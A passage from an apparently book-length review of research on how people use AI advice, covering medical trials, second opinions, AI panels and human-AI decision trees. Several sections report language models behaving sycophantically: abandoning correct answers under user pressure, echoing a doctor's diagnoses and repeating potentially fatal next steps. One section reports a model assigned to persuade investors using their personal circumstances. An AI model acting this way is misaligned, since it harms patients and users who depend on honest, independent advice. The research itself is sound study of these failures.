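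Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found a similar problem with real people. In the first of their two experiments, 72 online workers predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. Some saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the AI was right for similar people. The scores helped people trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but did not improve their decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge that complements the AI's. Explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on whether people trusted the AI at the right times.

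How a score is displayed matters too, as the jump in reported findings at Fogliato and colleagues' 60% flag threshold suggests.

Confidence scores from language models can themselves be misleading. In the law-school experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw its probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answer. Probabilities looked more promising in another experiment, in which 100 students solved visual puzzles and a specialised neural network spread its probabilities more widely across the options. Students who saw these probabilities scored 60.5%, the highest of any group, but not significantly higher than the other groups with AI help.

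Those students could have used the probabilities better. The researchers later applied a simple rule to the same answers, taking the AI's answer when its top option was much more probable than the next and keeping the student's answer otherwise. The rule would have scored 69.5%.

People also rely less on AI advice when they are more confident in their own answers. When students in the staged experiment disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 82% of the time if they had the lowest confidence in their own and 36% if they had the highest. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42% (the odds ratio of 0.58 mentioned earlier). Relying on the AI less when confident is a good policy only for people whose confidence is a reliable guide to when they are right.

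### A verdict or only the evidence

If explanations and confidence scores can make a wrong verdict more convincing, a designer could leave out the AI's verdict, explanation and score, and show people the material they need to reach their own verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this on a task in which people checked whether AI-written statements were true. They were interested in *amplified oversight*, the use of AI to help people supervise other AI systems whose work is hard to check.

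An AI assistant made the human checkers more accurate, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. The first display combined three elements, so the comparison does not show which of them caused the overreliance.

Evidence may work better here because a checker can compare a search result directly with the statement. In the exercise experiment described earlier, hiding the recommendation helped less because an explanation that praised running still made the AI's choice obvious. Search results are not written to defend an answer, although a badly chosen set could still point to the wrong one.

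People who see a model's answers tend to benefit mainly when the model is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, of which it had answered only 46 correctly. On those 46, assistance that showed people the model's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points compared with working alone. On the 76 questions the AI got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people adopted the AI's wrong answer more often than not.

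### Second opinions

Another person's opinion could warn someone that the AI is wrong. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Some also saw another worker's judgement of each review. The researchers chose these judgements to agree with the AI about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time.

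Second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer and felt more confident about the answers they got right. The effects were strongest when the second opinion disagreed with the AI most often.

The workers who often disagreed with the AI were poor advisers. A worker who agreed with it on only six of the 20 reviews could be right on at most 11, and only if the AI was right on all six. People still relied less on the AI after seeing these workers' opinions. The disagreement had made them more doubtful in general, including on the many reviews where the AI was right and the other worker was wrong.

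A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results when the second opinion supposedly came from another AI. The opinion's content mattered more than its source.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once overrelied less than comparable people who never saw one, and they did not underrely more. This happened only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may also differ from those who don't in ways that the comparison missed.

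### Panels of AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered, read each AI's prediction and reasons, and could then change their answer.

Predictions were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one for income (about 74% right compared with 71%) and dating (68% compared with 64%), but not clearly more accurate for reoffending. Advice from five AIs brought no further benefit in any task.

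In theory, five should beat three. If the AIs' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The chance that the majority is right depends on its lead:

odds that the majority is right = (0.7 / 0.3)^lead

A 3–2 split has a lead of one, so the odds that the majority is right are 7 to 3, the same as for a single AI. A 4–1 split has a lead of three, which gives odds of about 12.7 to 1. The next table compares these chances with how often people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

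| Split among five AIs | Majority right, if errors are independent | Switched, income | Switched, reoffending | Switched, dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People followed larger majorities more often, as they should. Accuracy improved after a 4–1 split but not after a 3–2 split. After a 3–2 split, people lost confidence and mostly kept their first answers, which may be why the two extra AIs did not help.

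Tsuchiya and Baba interpret these results as both conformity and sensible counting of opinions. Some participants said repeated agreement among the AIs felt like pressure, and others said they treated it as a majority vote. A single dissenter clearly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor reliance.

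Agreement among AIs is most dangerous when they share a mistake. When all three AIs contradicted a person's correct answer about someone's income, the person kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when the AIs were split. The AIs were trained on the same data, so their errors were probably not independent, and a unanimous panel was less reliable than it appears from the table. A hospital that bought three pneumonia detectors trained on the same X-rays would have the same problem.

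## What changes when the adviser is a language model?

Software that flags pneumonia on an X-ray gives the same result whether or not the radiologist has already entered a finding. Most of the image classifiers in the earlier medical experiments worked this way, so the order could affect what the doctors did but not what the AI advised. A language model's advice can change if the text it receives includes the radiologist's opinion. A human-first workflow may therefore protect the doctor from the model's influence but let the doctor's opinion influence the model's advice.

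The exchange can also continue. A doctor can challenge a language model's answer, and the model may give way, repeat itself or produce new arguments. (It can also question the doctor, like the systems that turned their explanations into questions.)

### A trial with seventy physicians

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians, 39 of whom were still in specialist training. The trial ran in the winter of 2024–25 and used a version of GPT-4 the researchers had customised with written instructions. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

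The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and could see its five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. The 43 in the human-first group first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised their answers.

The researchers instructed the model to analyse each case independently and then write a synthesis, identifying where it and the physician agreed and criticising each diagnosis. The human-first group received the synthesis straight after the model's analysis, while the AI-first group could choose whether to receive it. Everyone could then discuss the case with the model. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from.

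| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Human-first | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% |

The paper gives two figures for the AI alone, 90% in the abstract and 87% in the analysis that adjusted for differences between cases and physicians. The 90% figure is probably a median, since the discussion gives a median of 89.5%. Both figures are based on 30 of the model's answers. By either figure, physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone, so the trial found no complementarity.

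The three-point gap between the two orders was not significant (p = 0.22), and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points in favour of human-first to 8 in favour of AI-first. Everett and colleagues had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller one. That plan was optimistic because it counted cases rather than physicians, and one physician's cases tend to resemble each other. The groups were probably unequal because the researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five people.

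The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026), which matter most to a patient. These parts carried only four of the 19 marks, so the advantage was about a third of a mark per case and hardly affected the total. It was also one of several secondary results. The groups scored almost the same on the other 15 marks, which were for the possible diagnoses and the evidence about them.

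AI-first physicians took an average of 631 seconds per case and human-first physicians took 688, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Six people in the human-first group had not followed the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Without them, the human-first average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became significant (p = 0.016). But the researchers made this comparison afterwards and removed people from only one group.

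The 75% baseline comes from the human-first group's initial answers, so their seven-point gain includes any benefit from looking at the case again. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. These physicians were far more willing to revise their answers than Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists.

### The doctor's list in the model's answer

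During the sessions, one of the researchers noticed that the model's "independent" analysis often resembled what the physician had just typed. Everett and colleagues then checked 29 cases from each group, drawn from two of the six patients, comparing the model's lists with the diagnoses that human-first physicians had made before consulting it.

When the model was given a physician's three diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it was not given any physician's answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The model's instructions were to analyse the case before considering the physician's input.

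Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on the physician. A more charitable interpretation is that a physician's suspicions are evidence, so the AI had reason to include the physician's three diagnoses in its list of five. A human colleague might include them too. The method may also have exaggerated the overlap. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to decide whether diagnoses matched, and the advising AI may have reused the physician's wording, which would make matches easier to spot.

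The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only 29 cases, but a larger follow-up found the same pattern. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the six cases from the trial, with and without the physicians' submitted answers. The share of GPT-4o's lists that contained at least three of the physician's diagnoses was 8.3% without those answers and 79.4% with them.

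They also tested whether this does harm, using 61 published case records and 21 versions of eight models. When the model saw an expert's list that included the correct diagnosis, its own list was on average 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it too. When the expert's list left out the correct diagnosis, the model's list was on average 5.4 points less likely to include it. That drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model.

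In the second test, the doctor's input also contained next steps that could hurt the patient. Over 20 attempts at each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro on its higher reasoning setting repeated 11%. So the charitable interpretation fits only part of the evidence, because reading a good doctor's list helped every model, but some models also repeated dangerous suggestions.

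Even harmless copying makes agreement less informative. The radiologist with the hundred X-rays is right on 70 of them, and a language model would be right on 80 by itself. Suppose the model reads the radiologist's finding first and copies it in half of the 38 cases where they would have disagreed.

| | Independent model | Model that sometimes copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where they agree | 62 | 81 |
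| Radiologist right in those cases | 56 (90%) | 63 (78%) |
| Radiologist's mistakes that the model contradicts | 24 | 12 |

Agreement with an independent model would justify raising the radiologist's confidence from 70% to 90%, while agreement with the copying model justifies raising it only to 78%. Both kinds of agreement look identical on the screen. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 97% of the human-first group said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

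### Sycophancy or ordinary updating?

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. Researchers usually attribute it to training models on human ratings, because people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

A user's opinion alone can be enough to sway a model's answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an advanced student of the subject made little difference. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students who mentioned an answer when asking for help. Mentioning the right answer raised a model's accuracy by up to 14.7 percentage points, and mentioning a wrong one lowered it by up to 15. Smaller models were generally affected more than larger ones.

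These percentages depend heavily on the wording of the test. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, abandoned 54.7% of its correct answers when a user challenged them. That fell to 42.8% when the researchers moved an instruction to be concise from the challenge to the original question. The figures are therefore better for comparing conditions within an experiment than for predicting how often a model will abandon correct answers in a hospital.

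Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, dispute the idea that models are mainly trying to please users. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic questions the models could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only an independent grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference.

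On this view, the ability to revise an answer in light of new information is useful, but it produces sycophancy when the model gives the user's word too much weight. Consistent with this, an unsupported claim carried more weight when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. This view also helps explain why expertise mattered in one experiment and not the other. *When Truth Is Overridden* varied only what users claimed about themselves, while Shapira and colleagues compared the user with outside sources.

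A less sycophantic model may just be less likely to change its answer, regardless of who suggests the change. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected many that would have improved its answers.

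Lopez and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish good advice from bad when the doctor advises the model. After a model chose a diagnosis, a simulated doctor argued for a different one.

| Model | Switched from a wrong diagnosis to the doctor's right one | Switched from a right diagnosis to the doctor's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
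| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o gave way to almost any argument. Letting GPT-5 reason at length before answering made it much harder to mislead but much harder to correct, and the gap between the two columns fell from about 41 points to about 20. The extra reasoning made it less likely to follow the doctor, with no sign that it got better at telling when the doctor was right. But most models responded to the quality of the argument. Twenty of the 21 versions gave way more often to a plausible wrong diagnosis than to one that the evidence contradicted.

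### Getting the model's answer first

The simplest way to stop a doctor's opinion from influencing the model is to get the model's answer before it sees that opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that give way easily. The doctor does not have to see the answer straight away, so a hospital could still use a human-first workflow:

1. The software sends the case to the model without the doctor's opinion and stores the answer.
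2. The doctor records a provisional judgement.
3. The screen shows the doctor the stored answer.
4. The doctor and the model discuss the case, with the stored answer still visible.

Telling the model to ignore the doctor's opinion is easier but less reliable. Everett and colleagues' model was told to work independently, as were the models that Lopez and colleagues tested.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared telling a model to ignore which side the user was on with withholding that information. They gave two older models, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, both sides of 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning up after cooking. Both models tended to favour the side the user claimed to be on. Telling them to ignore this did not remove the bias, and telling GPT-4.1 not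 to be sycophantic made it favour the other side.

Showing each model the verdict of a copy that had judged the same dispute without knowing which side was the user's worked better. Both models usually accepted the copy's verdict, but not impartially. GPT-4.1 accepted it 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. This is a reason to show the doctor the stored answer directly, since a model that has read the doctor's opinion may not pass that answer on faithfully.

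The stored answer is independent of the doctor's opinion only if the case description is. If a doctor who suspects pneumonia writes the summary, it may mention the cough and leave out the swollen leg that points to a blood clot. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial pasted in complete cases that someone else had written, so the trial could not reveal this problem.

Never showing the model the doctor's opinion would also waste information, because the doctor may have noticed something that is not in the file. Storing the model's first answer and then sharing the doctor's opinion avoids this. If the model changes its answer, the doctor can see the change and ask why.

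Expressing doubt to the model may help when a separate answer is impractical. Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the doctor's input that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". Without it, a doctor's list that omitted the correct diagnosis cut the share of GPT-5's answers that included that diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding the statement closed that gap, and the models still benefited from experts' lists. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) likewise advises people to use cautious language when their information might be wrong.

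By contrast, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared 106 models and found that they agreed more with users who sounded unsure than with users who sounded confident. The type of doubt may explain the difference. Lopez and colleagues' doctors questioned their own reasoning, which gives a model grounds to consider other answers. The users in the larger comparison tentatively asked for agreement, for example by ending with "maybe?" instead of "right?".

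Another safeguard is to run the model several times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of its answers. In Lopez and colleagues' tests, models repeated an average of 32.1% of potentially fatal suggestions without this safeguard and 5.3% with it. The safeguard kept 73.1% of the helpful suggestions.

### Summaries and the sources behind them

Language models also summarise what other people have written, and websites often put the summary above the originals. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the effect of this order in a preregistered experiment. They showed 278 Americans four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

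Participants read each product's description and rated the product on five-point scales. They then saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and rated the product again. Finally, they saw the other and rated it a third time. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes conflicted.

People's attitudes moved towards the summary by about 0.9 points when they saw it first and 0.4 when they saw it after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchored on whatever they saw first, and that only the reviews could displace that anchor. When the two sources conflicted, the summary left people's attitudes unchanged 46% of the time, compared with 23% for the reviews.

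Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones. In the fitted model, a negative summary shown first lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by about 0.3. People may already have liked the products from their descriptions, which would have left more room for their ratings to fall than to rise.

The order effect could also have an explanation other than anchoring. A summary adds less once someone has read the reviews, so it makes sense to give it less weight then. Four detailed reviews can still add a lot after a summary, because they include details such as one buyer's account of a camera that failed during a photo shoot. The experiment had no right answers, so it cannot show whether people relied on the summaries too much.

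People also seemed to underestimate the summaries. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in 27–28%. But someone can change their mind because of a summary and still find the reviews more useful.

The summaries were more one-sided than real ones, because the researchers rewrote Amazon's text to make every point positive or every point negative. Participants also chose for an imaginary friend and spent no money. On a real website, the order could matter more than it did in the study, because people who see a summary first may never read the reviews.

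### An adviser that argues its case

A language model can tailor its arguments to the person it is talking to, which a fixed explanation cannot do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* reports a preregistered experiment on this with 240 American investors. The investors ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, gave their reasons, discussed the stocks with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The researchers assigned the model a ranking to defend. They chose stocks of similar appeal, so there was no correct ranking.

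For half of the participants, the model tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income and stage of life. This raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Matching the model's style to the person's personality, for example by using exclamation marks with extraverts, had no reliable effect.

People who received arguments about their own circumstances felt more influenced, but their ratings of the model's trustworthiness, intelligence and correctness did not detectably change. The effect on their decisions may be weaker than the rankings suggest. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each stock, from 0 to 100, and these ratings moved about 27 points towards the model's ranking whether or not it used personal details. Personal arguments may have changed close decisions without changing how much people liked each stock.

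The experiment also shows how a human-first workflow can let a language model argue against a person's initial judgement. The model received each person's ranking and reasons before its first message. Its prompt included instructions to acknowledge those reasons and, where it disagreed, to stress the main risk of the person's favourite stock. Even when it used neither personal details nor a matched style, 26.7% of people changed their ranking. The experiment had no group without a conversation, so it cannot show whether arguing back persuades people more than displaying a ranking alone.

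People may also move towards advice that they doubt. Those who started further from the model's ranking moved further towards it, although they judged it less correct. Much of the difference in movement arose because people who started closer had less distance to move. The share of the initial distance that people moved did not depend on where they started. This still differs from Yaniv's finding that people give less weight to advice that is further from their own answer.

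Conversation can also help people catch mistakes. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F as having a fever, then corrected itself when a physician noticed the error and challenged it. But 14 of the 43 physicians in the human-first group asked the model nothing further, compared with 3 of 27 in the AI-first group. All 14 still changed something in their answers after reading its response.

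## Is it better to keep human and AI judgements separate and combine them afterwards?

In nearly every workflow described so far, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides what to do with it. A hospital could instead collect the radiologist's and the software's findings separately and combine them by a fixed rule. The radiologist then couldn't follow bad advice or ignore good advice. One reason to try this is that people combine the two judgements poorly themselves.

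### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference |
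|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed answers | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Tasks that involve creating content, such as text or images, may be an exception. Only 34 of the results came from such tasks, but they were significantly better than the results from tasks that involved choosing among fixed answers.

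The other exception is tasks that people do better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

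In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The average therefore reflects how well people use advice, and is weak evidence about other ways of combining judgements. Results also varied widely between experiments, and most of the AI systems are old. Still, the physicians in Everett and colleagues' later trial with GPT-4 did not outperform the AI alone either.

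### A second person breaks the tie

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analyse a simple rule for combining separate judgements:

1. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

Cabitza and colleagues had found an arrangement like this the most accurate for three of the four medical tasks they compared in 2025.

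For yes-or-no cases, the tree's accuracy is easy to work out. Call the accuracy of each person *h* and that of the AI *a*, and assume that everyone's errors are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability h × a.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability h × (1 − a) × h.
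- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − h) × a × h.

Adding these gives:

accuracy = h·a + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)·a·h

If radiologists are right on 70% of X-rays and the AI on 80%, and a second radiologist decides the cases where the first disagrees with the AI, the final answer is right on 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%, of X-rays. That is more than the AI scores alone, and more than the 78% that the radiologist with the hundred X-rays scored after seeing the AI's advice. The first radiologist and the AI disagree on 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases, so a hundred X-rays need 138 human readings.

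The next table keeps the radiologists at 70% and varies the AI.

| AI alone | Hybrid confirmation tree | Cases that need a second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.2% | 46% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 42% |
| 80% | 82.6% | 38% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 34% |

The tree does worse than the AI in the bottom row because it overrules the AI whenever two radiologists contradict it. By the same odds calculation as for panels of AIs, two people who judge independently and are each right 70% of the time are right 84.5% of the time when they agree. If the AI is more accurate than that, letting the two radiologists overrule it lowers accuracy.

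In practice, errors are not independent, which makes it harder to justify using the tree instead of the AI alone. Two radiologists with similar training tend to miss the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses, deepfakes and forecasts of world events. The tree was 2–10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements, but the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets.

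The tree is therefore mainly an option for organisations that want a person to approve every decision. It also lets them choose which kind of mistake they would rather risk. A cancer clinic could set its AI to call a lesion malignant on slight suspicion. At the extreme, the AI would call every lesion malignant, and the tree would clear a patient only if two doctors judged the lesion benign.

### The tree against ordinary advice

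A hospital that already shows its doctors AI advice needs to know how the tree compares with showing advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the two in 10 datasets containing 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. Four datasets were medical, covering skin cancer and growths in the colon. The others included deepfakes, news headlines, the rearrest predictions that Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton had collected, and reviews of beers, books and hotels.

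For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI. If the first person in a pair agreed with the AI, they kept that answer. Otherwise, they used the second person's answer. They then compared the accuracy of this decision tree with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a likely range of 3.7 to 5.3. In four datasets, the gain was small or uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

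The difference came from how the two methods settled disagreements. The AI was right and the first person wrong in about 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in about 13%.

| | People with advice | Tiebreakers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer when the AI was right and the first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong and the first person right | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, which was a mistake when the AI was right and a good decision when it was wrong. Tiebreakers received no advice and had no earlier answer to defend. In 100 cases, the tree gains about eight right answers where the AI was right (top row) and loses about four where it was wrong (bottom row).

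Some of the reluctance to take advice may come from asking people to judge first. For the rearrest predictions, the researchers used only people who had answered before seeing the tool's prediction, and they rarely switched between yes and no. The tree's gain on these predictions was 5.8 points, the second largest of the 10. People who saw the advice from the start might have followed it more and reduced that gain.

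### Better judgement, or more agreement with the AI?

Berger and colleagues explain their results with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from which answer they lean towards. Here the two things are right and wrong advice. The *hit rate* H is how often people adopt right advice that contradicts them, and the *false alarm rate* F is how often they adopt wrong advice that contradicts them. If people never change an answer that matches the AI's, then:

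accuracy with advice = h·a + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)·a·H

The model turns the two rates into a measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), and a measure of reluctance to take advice, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who adopts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. A positive c means the person tends to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

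Across the datasets, people adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. These averages give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.43 and a response bias (c) of 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to take either. Berger and colleagues conclude that the tree does better for both reasons.

The same calculation for the tiebreakers suggests that reluctance mattered much more. Tiebreakers never saw the advice, but they agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of 0.48, barely higher than for people with advice, and a c of −0.31. These figures are rough because they come from averages over very different datasets, but they indicate that the tree did better mainly because its decisions matched the AI's more often, which improves accuracy when the AI is right in most disagreements.

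If so, following the AI alone should have worked about as well. In 100 cases, that would have settled 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly. The tree would also have settled about 21 correctly (0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13), although it did better than the AI in some datasets and worse in others.

The model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons, but this was not an independent test, because the researchers estimated H and F from the same data whose accuracy they were predicting. The model is more useful for working out what would have to change for advice to match the tree. On the hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people, people could have matched the tree by taking more advice, without getting better at judging it. On the book reviews, where people scored 88% and the AI 84%, changing how much advice they took would not have been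 enough. They would have had to become much better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

### Where the comparison favours the tree

The pairs in these studies were simulated from datasets in which nobody worked in a tree. The second person in each pair had judged an ordinary mix of cases, whereas a real tiebreaker would receive only disputed ones and would know it. That might make the tiebreaker more careful. The first radiologist might become less careful, knowing that someone else will catch some of the mistakes.

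The tiebreaker must also not know what the AI answered, which is harder to arrange than it seems. In a yes-or-no task, a tiebreaker who learns a colleague's answer also learns the AI's, because the AI must have given the opposite one. In many hospitals, the software also shows the AI's flag to anyone who opens the image. A tiebreaker who sees the flag is again receiving AI advice, which brings back the problems the tree is meant to avoid.

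The tree also uses more labour. The first person and the AI disagreed in 20–49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and each disagreement required a second person, whereas people who received AI advice worked alone. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of people, for example by having a second person with AI advice review the difficult cases. The researchers did not make that comparison.

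The tree's accuracy depends heavily on who breaks the tie. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, a strong tiebreaker made the tree 6 to 17 points more accurate than advice, while a weak one made it 1 to 3 points less accurate. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving senior doctors for the disputed cases. But the benefit of a strong tiebreaker is probably overstated. The researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers they then used in the tree, so some people ranked as strong because they were lucky on those cases.

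When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. It was more accurate overall only because the AI was right 77% of the time. Tiebreakers were right far less often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The two rates would have been equal if human and AI errors were unrelated, so the gap suggests that people struggle with many of the cases the AI gets wrong. And if the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the tree uses that answer without consulting a tiebreaker.

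Adding explanations to the AI's advice did not generally make people as accurate as the tree. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 versions of advice that included explanations, using another 50,390 judgements. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Three of the 11 were with versions that showed people highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's verdict, so they provide little evidence about advice. The three comparisons where the tree was less accurate all came from the hotel reviews, where tiebreakers were barely better than a coin flip.

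### Two readings of the same X-ray

The tree still requires a person to look at every case. An alternative is to let the AI decide some cases alone and give the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, based on the mistakes radiologists make when they see an AI's prediction.

Researchers asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from the chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with an AI's probability estimates, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 that used only the image. The researchers took the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

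The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

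Agarwal and colleagues describe how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own view using this equation:

log odds after advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before advice)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who combined the two correctly would have b and d both equal to 1. The radiologists' b was about 0.26 and their d was about 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence much too little weight.

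The harm came from a different error: radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same film as their own judgement. Giving good evidence too little weight would not alone explain the harm, because it still moves a radiologist in the right direction, though not far enough.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts the probability at 50% for one patient, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the 10% average, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence takes it as support for the diagnosis. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises from 50% to about 59%. But if the AI has already taken into account the shadow that worried the radiologist, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. If it has taken into account everything the radiologist knows, the right estimate is 30%. Ignoring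 this overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the assessments.

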